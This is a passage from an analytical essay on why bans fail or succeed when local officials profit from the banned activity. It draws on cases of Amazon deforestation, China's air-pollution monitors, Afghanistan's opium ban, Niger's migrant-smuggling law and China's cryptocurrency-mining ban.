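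The study's weakest point is its assumption that clouds affect clearing only through enforcement. Rain also makes it harder to burn felled trees and move machinery, and clouds can hide clearings from the satellites that researchers use to measure deforestation, so the result depends on how well the study allows for weather.

Enforcement seems to have cost the region little. The early version found no effect on farm production in the municipalities, although production might have suffered later, since newly cleared land can take years to reach full output. Climate Policy Initiative calculated that the benefits of enforcement would cover its cost at any carbon price above $0.76 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Assunção and colleagues report that displacement of loggers and farmers to neighbouring areas does not explain their results.

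The cloud comparison shows that better information helped Ibama, but it does not test for capture, because inspectors had the same stake in cloudy municipalities as in clear ones. Clouds affected only their ability to find deforestation.

In 2008 Brazil's federal government came closer to changing local officials' incentives when it published a list of 36 municipalities with severe deforestation. Landowners there faced closer inspection and stricter registration rules, even if they had cleared nothing illegally. A mayor who had gained support by ignoring illegal clearing now had voters who were harmed by it. To leave the list, a municipality had to reduce clearing and register most of its private land. Paragominas, in Pará, was the first to do so, in 2010. Clearing fell after the list was published, but other measures, including new conditions on farm credit, began at about the same time,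 so the fall does not show how much the list contributed.

Annual clearing across the Brazilian Amazon fell from nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 5,000 in 2012, but later rose to about 13,000 in the year to July 2021. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, criticised environmental fines and weakened enforcement. When satellite data showed clearing increasing in 2019, he disputed the figures, and his government dismissed the head of the space agency that produced them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva strengthened enforcement again from 2023, and clearing fell below 6,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2025.

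Higher prices for beef and soya may explain part of the increase in deforestation under Bolsonaro, but the satellites still sent alerts throughout his presidency. These alerts had allowed the federal government to enforce the law without relying on mayors, but enforcement still depended on the president's willingness to use them.

### Air monitors that officials could not adjust

Satellites gave Brazil's government information that local officials had not supplied, but China's government often relied on officials to report on their own performance. In 2004 it set each province limits on accidental deaths, called "death ceilings". Exceeding them would harm officials' chances of promotion. The ceilings gave officials a reason to hide accidents as well as prevent them, and Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found signs that local governments were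 manipulating the number of deaths they reported.

Air pollution posed the same problem. Under an earlier system, cities reported their own number of "Blue Sky Days", when pollution stayed below a set limit. ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* says researchers found suspiciously many readings just below the limit. From 2013 the government built a network of about 1,500 automatic stations that sent readings directly to the central authorities.

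In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across, from just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Actual pollution should not jump the day a city changes its monitoring system, so a sudden rise in reported pollution suggests that the earlier readings were too low.

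Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. The estimates showed a rise in more than 70 per cent of cities, according to the American Economic Association, and 33 of the estimates were statistically significant on their own. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the new equipment may have measured pollution differently, even where nobody had altered the old readings. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. The finding for polluted cities fits manipulation, because officials there had more pollution to hide, but poorer cities may have had worse equipment before the change.

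Of these studies, the air study most clearly rules out changes in capacity or demand as explanations, because neither is likely to change overnight in hundreds of places on different dates. But it measures honesty in reporting, not enforcement. Officials had the same interest in low readings before and after automation, and lost only the opportunity to alter them. The comparison of native vice-governors in Chinese mining provinces is better evidence of how an official's ties affect enforcement, though it is much less precise. The Indonesian study shows how competition between officials can increase illegal activity, while the Amazon study mainly shows what a willing agency can do with better information.

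### What independent measurement can replace

Independent measurement can replace a local official's report on his own district. In the honesty condition, it raises the chance of detection, because a superior can compare what the official did with what happened on the ground. The superior can also more easily punish an official who takes no bribe but doesn't enforce the ban. An inspector who ignored an illegal forest clearing could once claim he didn't know about it, but that is harder if he received an alert with its location.

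The public can use the information too. After China automated its air monitors, online searches for face masks and air filters increased. People could protect themselves from pollution even if local officials did nothing to reduce it.

Measurement works best when the banned activity leaves a trace that is hard to hide and easy to connect to a place. Cleared forest is visible from space, and China later used electricity records to look for hidden cryptocurrency mines. A mine owner's payment to a police chief leaves no such trace. Even a good measurement may not identify who broke the law. A PM10 monitor records particles from every factory, road and building site nearby, so inspectors still have to find the source.

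For the evidence to lead to enforcement, inspectors must also reach the site, courts must uphold the penalties, and ministers must support both. If the local police and jurors depend on the activity, they may ignore even an accurate alert.

Local governments can capture the companies that monitor pollution. Research on Chinese pollution control, described in ABFER's slides, traces new ties between local governments and the companies responsible for monitoring. Governments gave those companies procurement contracts, and underreporting followed. Officials no longer controlled the readings once the stations were automatic, but a company that wanted more government business still had a reason to keep them low.

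## Bans in regions that live on the banned trade: Afghanistan and Niger, 2000–2026

Afghanistan and Niger both banned trades that local economies depended on and that officials had taken a share of. The Taliban banned opium throughout Afghanistan in April 2022. For three harvests farmers planted about a twentieth of the area they had planted before the ban, but in 2026 they planted four times as much as the year before. A government can use satellites to find poppy fields, but the farmers still need another way to earn a living. In the mountains of Badakhshan, in the north-east, local officials already know about some of the fields because their relatives own them. Niger outlawed migrant smuggling in 2015, enforced the law with European money from 2016 and repealed it in 2023.

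### What opium paid for

Poppies tolerate dry land well. Opium also keeps well, so farmers can save it or borrow against it, and weeding and harvesting provide work for landless people, as Foschini and Bjelica explain in *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* (2025) for the research organisation Afghanistan Analysts Network. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that a hectare of wheat earned about $770 in 2023 and a hectare of poppy $10,000, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026).

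The ban itself created much of that gap. Before the ban, opium sold for about $100 a kilogram. At that price, a hectare yielding 30 kilograms would have earned about $3,000, which is four times as much as wheat rather than thirteen times.

Officials on both sides of Afghanistan's war profited from the opium trade. The Taliban earned substantial income from informal taxes on it, according to Drug Policy Foundation's *Taliban Opium Ban*. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug-policy expert at the Brookings Institution, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that the families of some Taliban leaders had made a great deal of money from the illegal economy, as had senior officials of the previous government.

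### Earlier bans

In 1958 Afghanistan's royal government, under international pressure, banned opium nationwide but enforced the ban only in Badakhshan. According to a historian quoted in *Opium Cultivation in Badakhshan* (Bjelica and Foschini 2024), the province's ethnic minorities posed less of a threat to the state than the Pashtun tribes elsewhere. The government and the UN promised food aid and other ways to earn a living, but these were slow to arrive, and some farmers went back to growing poppies.

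The Taliban first banned poppy cultivation in July 2000. UN surveys recorded a fall from about 82,000 hectares that year to 8,000 in 2001. The share grown in Badakhshan, which the Taliban did not control, rose from 3 per cent of the national poppy area to 79 per cent. The American-led invasion then removed the Taliban, and farmers replanted. The ban had lasted one harvest, too short to show whether it could have survived.

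The republic that followed had far more outside help. The United States spent more than $8 billion on fighting Afghan drugs between 2002 and 2017, yet in 2017 farmers planted a record 328,000 hectares of poppy. Some local successes did not last. National Geographic's *Opium Wars* reports that in Badakhshan the area under poppy fell from 9,000 acres (about 3,600 hectares) to fewer than 1,500 acres in the two years after a new police chief took over in 2007. Bjelica and Foschini also attribute the decline to aid programmes, bad weather and exhausted soil. By 2017 the province was growing 8,300 hectares, more than twice the 2007 area.

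Under the republic, local officials also sent eradication teams to destroy their rivals' crops while sparing their own. These officials could therefore report an energetic campaign that mainly helped one grower against another.

### The ban of April 2022

The Taliban let farmers harvest the crop already in the ground, so the ban first affected the poppies sown that autumn. UNODC estimated that farmers grew 232,000 hectares of poppy in 2022, 10,800 in 2023 and 12,800 in 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). Its estimate fell to 10,200 hectares in 2025 (UNODC, *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025*, 2025) and rose to 43,300 in 2026 (ABC Color, *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto*, 2026).

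David Mansfield has studied Afghan opium for decades and works with Alcis, a company that maps crops from satellite images. Mansfield (2023) wrote in *Truly unprecedented* that the Taliban had exceeded expectations and cut cultivation to levels not seen since 2001. In Helmand, the southern province that had grown more than half the crop, UNODC's estimate of poppy cultivation fell from 122,045 hectares to 142.

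Alcis and UNODC agree about the collapse in 2023 but not about what came next.

| Hectares of poppy | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, UNODC | 232,000 | 10,800 | 12,800 |
| Afghanistan, Alcis | about 211,000 | 22,693 | 7,382 |
| Badakhshan, UNODC | 4,305 | 1,573 | 7,408 |
| Badakhshan, Alcis | 4,913 | 6,795 | 3,636 |

*Understanding the Implications of the Taliban’s Opium Ban in Afghanistan*, published by the American peace research institute USIP, makes a good case for Alcis's estimates. The company examines repeated images of all the country's farmland, while UNODC's images covered only 17 or 18 per cent of arable land in those years. A sample that small can easily miss a crop that has become rare. If UNODC missed many fields in 2023, the increase it reported for 2024 may not have happened.

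### The value of stored opium

The ban hurt some growers badly and made others, who had opium in storage, rich. UNODC estimated that Afghans held 13,200 tons of opiates at the end of 2022, after several years of overproduction. The price of opium rose from about $100 a kilogram to more than $1,000 in December 2023, and still averaged $730 in June 2024. For a landowner with 100 kilograms stored, that raised the value of his stock from about $10,000 to $73,000. Wheat brought in $770 a hectare, so he would have needed to harvest about 80 hectares of it to earn the difference.

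According to USIP's account of Mansfield's research, larger landowners planted wheat and other food for their families, and sold some opium from these stocks whenever they needed cash. The Taliban banned trade as well as cultivation, but enforced the ban much less strictly against traders. In April 2024 Mansfield and Alcis reported that traders were still selling opium openly in markets across the country, including in areas that had grown none since 2022.

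The men best placed to obstruct the ban in Helmand and Kandahar thus had a reason to support it, at least until their opium stocks ran out. The Taliban may also have kept some of their income. The Drug Policy Foundation suggested that they might even profit from the ban by taxing sales of stored opium.

Sharecroppers and labourers had nothing to sell at the new price. A UNODC survey in Badakhshan, Kunduz and Balkh found that 85 per cent of households had not fully replaced their lost poppy income, according to LiFO's *Αφγανιστάν* (2025).

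Stored opium doesn't fully explain why the south complied. The Taliban had longstanding support there and relied more on sermons and village elders than on destroying fields. They also made arrests. A man in Helmand said officials had jailed people for one to three months during the sowing season, which he thought was meant to frighten everyone else. In the eastern province of Nangarhar, where some farmers had little land and probably little stored opium, cultivation still fell by 90 per cent in 2023.

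### Badakhshan's commanders

The Taliban had few village networks in Badakhshan, and armed opponents were still active there. To build support, the Taliban generally left local commanders in charge of their home districts, although they moved commanders around elsewhere. Many of the Badakhshan commanders had relatives among the poppy farmers, who were poor and lacked the opium stocks that southern landowners held. Bjelica and Foschini conclude that these commanders expected the ban to cause hardship and tolerated some planting.

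This looks like forbearance, even though nobody elected the commanders. The mayors Holland studied in Lima feared losing votes, while a commander in Badakhshan had to worry that his neighbours might join an armed group.

Some officials also took money. Farmers told Bjelica and Foschini that they had promised district or provincial authorities a share of their profits to spare the next crop. The same official may spare a relative's field out of sympathy and charge a stranger to spare his. Other farmers said that local officials kept eradication teams off their own land and sent them to their rivals' fields, as their predecessors had done under the republic.

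At the end of 2023 the central government appointed a governor from Kandahar, and the following spring it brought in troops from neighbouring areas after local officials failed to cooperate. Soldiers shot and killed protesting farmers in May 2024. Fasihuddin Fitrat, the Taliban's chief of staff and a native of Badakhshan, negotiated a settlement under which only local Taliban would destroy the fields, although they had been reluctant to do so.

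Farmers in Badakhshan do their main sowing in October and November, before the new governor arrived, so he can't have had much to do with the change in the area under poppy in 2024. Alcis estimates that the area fell by 46 per cent that year, while UNODC estimates that it rose more than fourfold. Neither estimate is a good test of whether replacing local men with an outsider reduced capture.

A Taliban commander in Argu district told Foschini and Bjelica that in 2025 the government sent about 800 armed men from other provinces. He said all the local Taliban opposed eradication except the managers of the counter-narcotics departments. In Argu, the outsiders arrested around thirty people but failed to destroy the poppies. That summer, fighting over eradication in Khash district killed at least 15 residents, according to an unofficial count that Radio Azadi could not confirm (*در درگیری میان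 افراد طالبان و مردم محل در بدخشان*).

Farmers in other provinces evaded the ban more quietly. Farmers in Helmand planted behind walls two or three metres high, because officials treated the enclosed land as a home and needed a court order to enter. In Pasaband, a district of Ghor province, a small-scale opium trader said that growers had an arrangement with the police chief under which they collected the opium, then invited his men to destroy the plants and film themselves doing it.

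The Taliban's leader replaced Helmand's police chief because the chief had protected his own tribe's crops from eradication. Yet an elder in another part of the province told Foschini and Bjelica that eradication was milder the next year. Although this is only one account, it suggests that enforcement faced obstacles other than the chief's loyalty to his tribe.

### The harvest of 2026

The 2026 increase is too large to be just an estimation error. The Taliban argue that the true area was about half of UNODC's 43,300 hectares because they had destroyed 22,000, but even half would be twice UNODC's total for 2025. UNODC could not verify the destruction and says its estimate already takes it into account. In 2024 the Taliban had claimed to have destroyed 16,000 hectares, more than UNODC thought the whole country had planted, and admitted that some officers had left their GPS devices running.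 Mansfield (2026), in *The return of the Golden Crescent?*, also found signs of more planting, especially in Badakhshan.

*Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) places about three-quarters of the poppy area, roughly 32,000 hectares, in the north-east. If Badakhshan had at least half of that, it passed its previous record of 15,600 hectares. An outside governor and outside troops had not been enough to enforce the ban there.

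Bjelica also reports significant increases in Helmand and in Badghis, in the north-west. Farmers blamed debt, lack of water and poor returns from legal crops. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that cotton prices had fallen by about two-thirds, which growers attributed to Pakistan's closure of the border.

Southern landowners may also be running out of stored opium. UNODC thinks recent seizures point to shrinking stocks, although Mansfield describes the stocks as still substantial. He found farmers from the south-west moving to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppies, some on large drip-irrigated plots. Moving lets experienced growers keep working while Helmand's fields stay mostly clear of poppies.

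### Niger's law and the road through Agadez

Agadez, in northern Niger, is the last large town before the desert crossing to Libya. It lost its tourists after a Tuareg rebellion in 2007–09 and a series of kidnappings. When Libya's government fell in 2011, carrying migrants north became one of the town's main sources of income. Several thousand people worked as drivers, recruiters and landlords, and others sold the travellers food and water containers.

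The business operated openly. Citizens of most West African countries could travel legally as far as Agadez, and each week pickup trucks full of passengers left for the north with a military convoy. Police and soldiers charged them at checkpoints along the way. In 2013 Niger's anti-corruption agency, HALCIA, found that the security forces relied on such payments for fuel and spare parts. The forces were in much the same position as the Indian police stations that could not afford petrol for patrols.

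In October 2013, 92 migrants died in the desert near the Algerian border after their vehicles broke down. Niger's government promised to act, and on 26 May 2015 it enacted Law 2015-36, which UNODC had helped to draft. The law punished migrant smuggling with five to ten years in prison, and longer in aggravated cases. Much of the pressure to enforce it came from European governments, which wanted fewer people to reach the Mediterranean. Britain had applied similar pressure under the slave-trade treaties.

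Little changed until mid-2016. By then the European Union had set up an Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, and Niger became one of its main recipients. Some of the money went directly into the state budget, on conditions that included better border control. A European mission also trained the police and opened an office in Agadez. The police began to arrest drivers and impounded more than 100 vehicles.

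The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, counted about 330,000 people travelling north out of Niger in 2016 and about 70,000 in 2017. The real fall was probably smaller, because the agency counted people on the main routes and drivers now took unmarked tracks instead. These tracks were far from wells and army patrols, so a breakdown was more likely to kill passengers. Some of the traffic moved to Chad. Fares rose, so a driver who escaped arrest could earn more per passenger than before, much as in Becker and colleagues' model of illegal markets.

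Many of the same soldiers and police had escorted or taxed this traffic a year earlier, so a lack of manpower does not explain why they let it through. But European support gave them equipment and training and also led the government to want arrests, and these effects are hard to separate.

The EU also paid for a programme that offered former smugglers about 1.5 million CFA francs (€2,300) per project to start other businesses. A pickup with 25 passengers paying 150,000 francs each would bring in 3.75 million on a single trip, before fuel and bribes. Thousands of people applied, but by 2018 only a few hundred had received help.

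On 26 July 2023 soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, who had been interior minister when the crackdown began. The EU suspended its budget support and security cooperation. On 25 November the new military government repealed the law, arguing that Niger had passed it under foreign influence and against its citizens' interests. The repeal also cancelled past convictions.

Drivers in Agadez soon went back to work openly, and pickups again joined the military convoys. Sea arrivals in Italy fell from about 157,000 in 2023 to 66,000 in 2024, as Tunisia and Libya stopped more boats, although some governments had feared that the reopened road would increase crossings to Europe. Algeria expelled more than 31,000 people to Niger in 2024, and soldiers left many of them in the desert near the border.

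### Force, compensation and unequal losses

The Taliban used the most force in Badakhshan and got the least compliance there. This doesn't prove force was useless, because governments send soldiers where people resist, just as Brazilian inspectors issue most fines where deforestation is worst. Fear of arrest probably helped keep Helmand's fields clear in 2023. But farmers have less reason to fear a threat of force when the local men who must carry it out side with them.

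Outside money was neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcing a ban. The Afghan republic received billions and failed to suppress poppy cultivation, while the Taliban cut it by about nine-tenths without being paid. Their leader presented the ban as a religious duty, and they also hoped it would win them international recognition. In Niger, European money probably did change what the government wanted from its police. But the repeal does not show that the law depended on this money alone, because the new rulers were also in a dispute with the EU and wanted support in the north. Earlier governments had tolerated smuggling there, partly to keep former rebels peaceful.

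Who lost money explains more of the contrast, particularly between Helmand and Agadez. In Helmand, many of the powerful people who could have resisted the ban made money from it. In Agadez, drivers and vehicle owners lost their income, while much of the compensation went to the national government. Smugglers sold transport, which can't be stored, so they had no stock from the previous year to sell at a higher price, as opium farmers did.

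Neither country did much for people who had no stocks and no political connections. The Taliban promised farmers in Badakhshan support for other crops, then told them a year later that there was no money. One crop that officials promoted there, the spice plant asafoetida, takes several years to produce an income. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, asked for international help with alternative livelihoods (Independent en Español, *La ONU reporta fuerte alza del cultivo de amapola en Afganistán*, 2026). USIP doubts that aid could replace the lost income without years of wider economic growth.

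High prices can compensate landowners only while their opium stocks last, and they also make planting more profitable. In 2026 opium sold for about $500 a kilogram and farmers harvested about 34 kilograms a hectare, so a hectare of poppy was worth about $17,000. At the price before the ban, the same harvest would have been worth $3,400.

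## China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, 2017–2026

A cryptocurrency mine is a warehouse of computers that use electricity to earn digital coins. The computers race to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds a batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and receives new coins. From the road, a mine looks much like a data centre, since both are large sheds with rows of hot machines, cooling fans and a high-capacity power connection.

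More than half of the world's Bitcoin mining took place in China until May 2021, when the central government banned it. Some miners then moved abroad, and others kept mining in secret. By one estimate, China still had about an eighth of the world's mining in mid-2026.

### Surplus power and high-tech prestige

Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan had nearly 90 per cent of China's Bitcoin mining before the ban, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). All four provinces produced more electricity than they used. Fortune (2021) reported that Xinjiang alone had nearly 36 per cent of the world's mining capacity because it had cheap coal power, cold weather and a weak grid that sometimes left power unsold. When a flooded coal mine there forced a nearby power plant to close in April 2021, about a third of the world's Bitcoin capacity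 shut down within days.

In Sichuan and Yunnan, the surplus power came from hydroelectric dams during the summer rains. Fortune described miners moving their machines south from Xinjiang for about four months a year to use it. The two provinces had 63 per cent of China's mining in the wet season and 30 per cent in the dry season.

A power plant with unsold electricity profits from selling it to a mine at almost any price above its running costs. Local governments gained too. A miner named Lee told Forkast that many of them had worked with miners to raise extra public revenue. According to Sixth Tone, they were also eager to attract industries they saw as "high-tech". In June 2021 Sichuan ordered 26 mines to close, and Feng and Borak found that nine of them had recently been model enterprises, praised for using up the province's spare power.

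### Fuzhou's "supercomputing" centre

Fuzhou, in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi, was outside the four main mining provinces. (The capital of Fujian is a different Fuzhou.) Xiao Yi became Communist Party secretary of the Jiangxi city in 2015, a post that can carry more power than the mayor's, and he wanted the city to have a digital economy.

Lin Qingxing, who controlled a local company, offered Xiao one. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023) describes a documentary by state television and the party's anti-corruption agency in which both men later appeared. Lin recalled telling Xiao that his company mined cryptocurrency, that Fuzhou needed such a business and that it would count as a political achievement. He also told Xiao that an official and a businessman learn whether they are really friends only after the official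 retires, and that he was willing to return the favour.

In 2017 the two men signed a deal in Germany with Genesis Mining, then one of the world's biggest mining companies. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), the city would provide land, resources and political support, Lin's company would build and run the site, and Genesis would supply the machines. The partners planned to invest more than $1.6 billion in "supercomputing" data centres with room for half a million servers. The city's announcement did not explicitly mention cryptocurrency. Lin and Genesis had already set up a $600 million centre in Fuzhou that could hold 24,000 machines.

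In 2018 the central government told local governments to help mining companies leave the market, and banned new mining projects under any guise. Xiao continued to support Lin's company, for which he obtained subsidies, loans and guarantees worth more than 2.4 billion yuan. From 2017 to 2020 the company ran about 160,000 machines, which used around a tenth of the city's electricity.

The company used so much electricity that anyone who checked the city's power records might have noticed it, so Xiao told government departments to make up statistics and move the company's consumption into a different category. Shen (2023) reports in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* that Xiao presented the company as a big-data and cloud-computing business and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. An employee remembered days when seven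 or eight groups of visitors came to learn from the company's success.

The business partners fell out in September 2018. Lin accused Genesis of paying its electricity bills late and began sending its coins to his own accounts instead of handing them over. Genesis sued in a Fuzhou court in 2019 to recover 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 specialised Bitcoin machines. These numbers are consistent with the official total of 160,000 machines. If the graphics processors were installed six to a machine, a common arrangement, they would have filled about 93,000 machines, bringing the total to about 154,000.

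People familiar with the lawsuit told The Block that the local government's protection of Lin held the case back at first. Genesis then raised the matter through the German embassy, which a Chinese customer could not have done. China's Supreme Court eventually ordered the return of nearly half a million processors.

The authorities placed Xiao under investigation in May 2021, and in August 2023 a court in Hangzhou, in a neighbouring province, sentenced him to life in prison. Cao (2023), in *Former adviser jailed for bribery*, reports that the life sentence was for accepting more than 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes between 2008 and 2021 for help with construction contracts, projects and promotions. Xiao also received six years for abuse of power between 2017 and 2021, which covered the subsidies, finance and guaranteed electricity he gave to cryptocurrency businesses. Cao does not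 connect any particular bribe with mining. People had promised Xiao about 58 million yuan that he had not yet received, but it is unclear whether this included Lin's promised favour.

The German deal, the years of heavy electricity use and the false statistics all came before the national ban of 2021. Xiao was defying the order of 2018, which seems to have had little effect elsewhere, since George and colleagues date the first government restrictions on mining to 2021. His case is good evidence of how a city can hide a large mine from its superiors, but weaker evidence of how officials behaved once all mining was illegal. TechNode reported that some people in the industry suspected, without offering proof, that the lawsuit helped bring about the ban.

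Xiao said in the documentary that he had put his "so-called 'achievements'" before the people of Fuzhou. He was awaiting his verdict when he made this televised confession, so it is weak evidence of his motives, though a career motive fits what he did. Fuzhou depended on the mine far less than Prum depends on its casinos. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when the company closed, a small number for a city, while the government had risked 2.4 billion yuan in support.

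### Cutting off the electricity

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia published eight measures against it on 25 May. Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to close on 9 June, and Yunnan said on 12 June that it would cut off miners' power. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to find mines and stop supplying them at once, and barred local authorities from approving new ones.

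Power companies could close a mine without a raid or a trial if it used the public grid. Some miners in Yunnan bought electricity directly from power plants to avoid the grid's fees. The province planned to make them connect to the grid, and Fortune (2021) noted that this would let officials cut them off later.

In September 2021 the central government ordered closer monitoring of electricity use to find hidden mines. Like the automatic air monitors, this made enforcement depend less on what local officials chose to report. But small mines are hard to spot in power records. In the coastal province of Jiangsu, investigators searched internet traffic for computers connected to mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and share the earnings. They found 4,502 internet addresses, according to Forkast. The machines behind these addresses used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, only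 0.01 per cent of the province's electricity.

Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that the searches in Jiangsu and neighbouring Zhejiang uncovered hundreds of miners at public institutions. Whoever ran these machines kept the coins and left the electricity bill to the institution. Zhejiang's inspectors traced internet addresses to public offices and found piles of machines. In Guangzhou, investigators found 190 machines in a fake charging station for electric cars, where heavy power use would have looked normal. Forkast reported that the machines had run for more than 1,000 hours.

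That November the central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would concentrate on large mines and those backed by state-owned companies. It also threatened to charge offenders punitive electricity prices.

### What the ban changed

George and colleagues estimated the ban's effect by comparing changes in electricity use in the four mining provinces with changes in the rest of China over the same months. After the ban, each mining province used on average 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month less than expected, a fall of about 5 per cent. The four provinces together saved 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59 per cent of China's electricity, which is equivalent to a constant load of about 6.4 gigawatts.

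Covid restrictions and government energy targets do not seem to explain the fall, because the result was similar when the researchers allowed for both. But because there were only four mining provinces, other local events could still have affected the estimate.

Electricity use fell clearly in three of the provinces but not in Sichuan, where miners may have bought power from the many small dams without going through the public grid. Sichuan's government was also more lenient at first. It issued strict orders only four weeks after Beijing's announcement, when the summer rains meant there was more hydropower to sell. The small dams suggest incapacity and the delay suggests forbearance or capture, but the electricity figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

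Many mining machines left China after the ban. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose, and much of the equipment went to states that already had cryptocurrency mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Old coal-fired power stations met much of the new demand for electricity there. This displacement cancelled about a third of the ban's effect on electricity use and fossil-fuel generation in the two countries combined.

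Kazakhstan had 18 per cent of the world's mining by August 2021. After repeated power cuts, its government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

### How researchers guess where a mine is

Anyone can estimate how much Bitcoin mining takes place worldwide from the currency's public ledger, which shows how fast the machines are solving puzzles but not where they are. To estimate their locations, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, asked several large mining pools where their members' internet addresses appeared to be. According to its *Methodology*, the pools covered between 32 and 38 per cent of world mining, and the centre assumed that the rest had the same geographic distribution.

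A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network or a proxy server, which makes his connection appear to come from somewhere else. The centre's figures placed 3 per cent of world mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although it knew of no significant mines in either country. Most of the pools had also once been based in China, so the sample may not have represented the world well.

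The table's figures are based on the Cambridge centre's data up to January 2022, when those data end. The later figures are estimates by Luxor, a company that sells software and services to miners. Luxor combines data from mining pools with data on sales of mining machines and the use of software like its own, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). An exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle.

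| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Exahashes per second in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | over 50% | not given |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in one month. Many probably kept mining through the summer behind foreign proxies, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

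The centre's own numbers support this explanation. They imply that world mining grew by about 16 exahashes per second between August and September 2021, while China's reported mining grew by 30. Unless miners in other countries switched off many machines that month, roughly half of China's apparent recovery must have come from machines that the centre had already counted in other countries.

Mining is harder to hide in electricity records. Using a proxy does not change a meter reading, and reclassifying a mine, as officials did in Fuzhou, does not change total electricity use. The fall in electricity use is therefore the best evidence that the ban closed many mines, although the records can miss power from small private dams.

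Estimates of China's recent share of world mining capacity differ. CryptoQuant, a data company, told Reuters in November 2025 that it was 15 to 20 per cent, when Luxor's figure was about 14. By Luxor's estimate, China's mining has grown although its share has fallen. China had about half of the world's 149 exahashes per second in January 2021, or about 75, and Luxor put it at 115 in mid-2026. Newer machines need much less electricity for each guess, however. If each machine made 200 trillion guesses a second and drew 3.5 kilowatts, which is typical of a recent model, China would need about 575,000 machines drawing 2 gigawatts in total to reach 115 exahashes per second. That is less than a third of the load that the ban removed, though older machines would use more.

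### Protected or well hidden

Some miners survived by being small, scattered or mobile. That probably explains much of the mining that continued in 2021, when machines were already in place and small dams had power to sell. It is a less convincing explanation of the mining that Luxor reports today. Hiding 575,000 machines would take about 3,000 sites the size of the fake charging station in Guangzhou, which held 190.

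Larger sites are easier to run, but someone has to connect them to a power supply and ignore what they do. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* quotes a miner in Xinjiang as saying that new mines were under construction and that much of the region's electricity could not be sent elsewhere. A person at a company that makes mining machines told Reuters that some local governments short of cash had built too many data centres, leaving surplus power and computing capacity for miners to use. Mining machines are still legal to make and sell in China, where Canaan, one of the biggest manufacturers, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in 2024, up from 3 per cent in 2022.

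People don't usually build mines they expect to be raided, so new construction suggests that some officials tolerate mining. It is unclear whether those officials take bribes, want to recover the cost of an empty data centre, or have no reason to look. In his first reaction to the ban, Lee, the miner who spoke to Forkast, predicted that connections would matter: "Whoever has better 'guanxi' or stronger networks could stay."

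Nobody has published figures that separate hidden from protected mining, or that break down mining by province since the ban. Even the best-known recent enforcement is poorly documented. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) repeats, without confirming, anonymous claims that police there had seized hundreds of thousands of machines. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) attributes an 8 per cent fall in Chinese mining over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin had lost about half its value since October 2025, which pushed miners everywhere to switch off old machines, but China was the only one of the three largest mining countries where mining fell over the year. If enforcement did cause the fall, earlier inaction in Xinjiang was partly a choice.

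### How far an AI data centre resembles a mine

AI companies, like cryptocurrency miners, now want sites in remote places with plentiful power. China is moving data centres to deserts that have it, as Zhao, Fan and Han (2026) report in *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. In April 2026 the solar developer Jinko Power announced a 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion) computing centre with a capacity of 1 gigawatt in the desert city of Zhongwei, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The centre would be too large to disguise as a charging station, since all the mining that investigators found in Jiangsu averaged about 11 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of its capacity.

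AI sites also cost more and are harder to move. *Mining Faces AI Competition* (Frances, 2026) gives industry figures of $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt for mining infrastructure and $8 million to $15 million for AI infrastructure. The Zhongwei budget comes to $3.6 million per megawatt, so the gap may be narrower in China. A mining company can put machines in containers, run them on intermittent power and switch them off when supply is short. AI work usually needs nearly continuous power, so a small dam with a dry season is a poor source.

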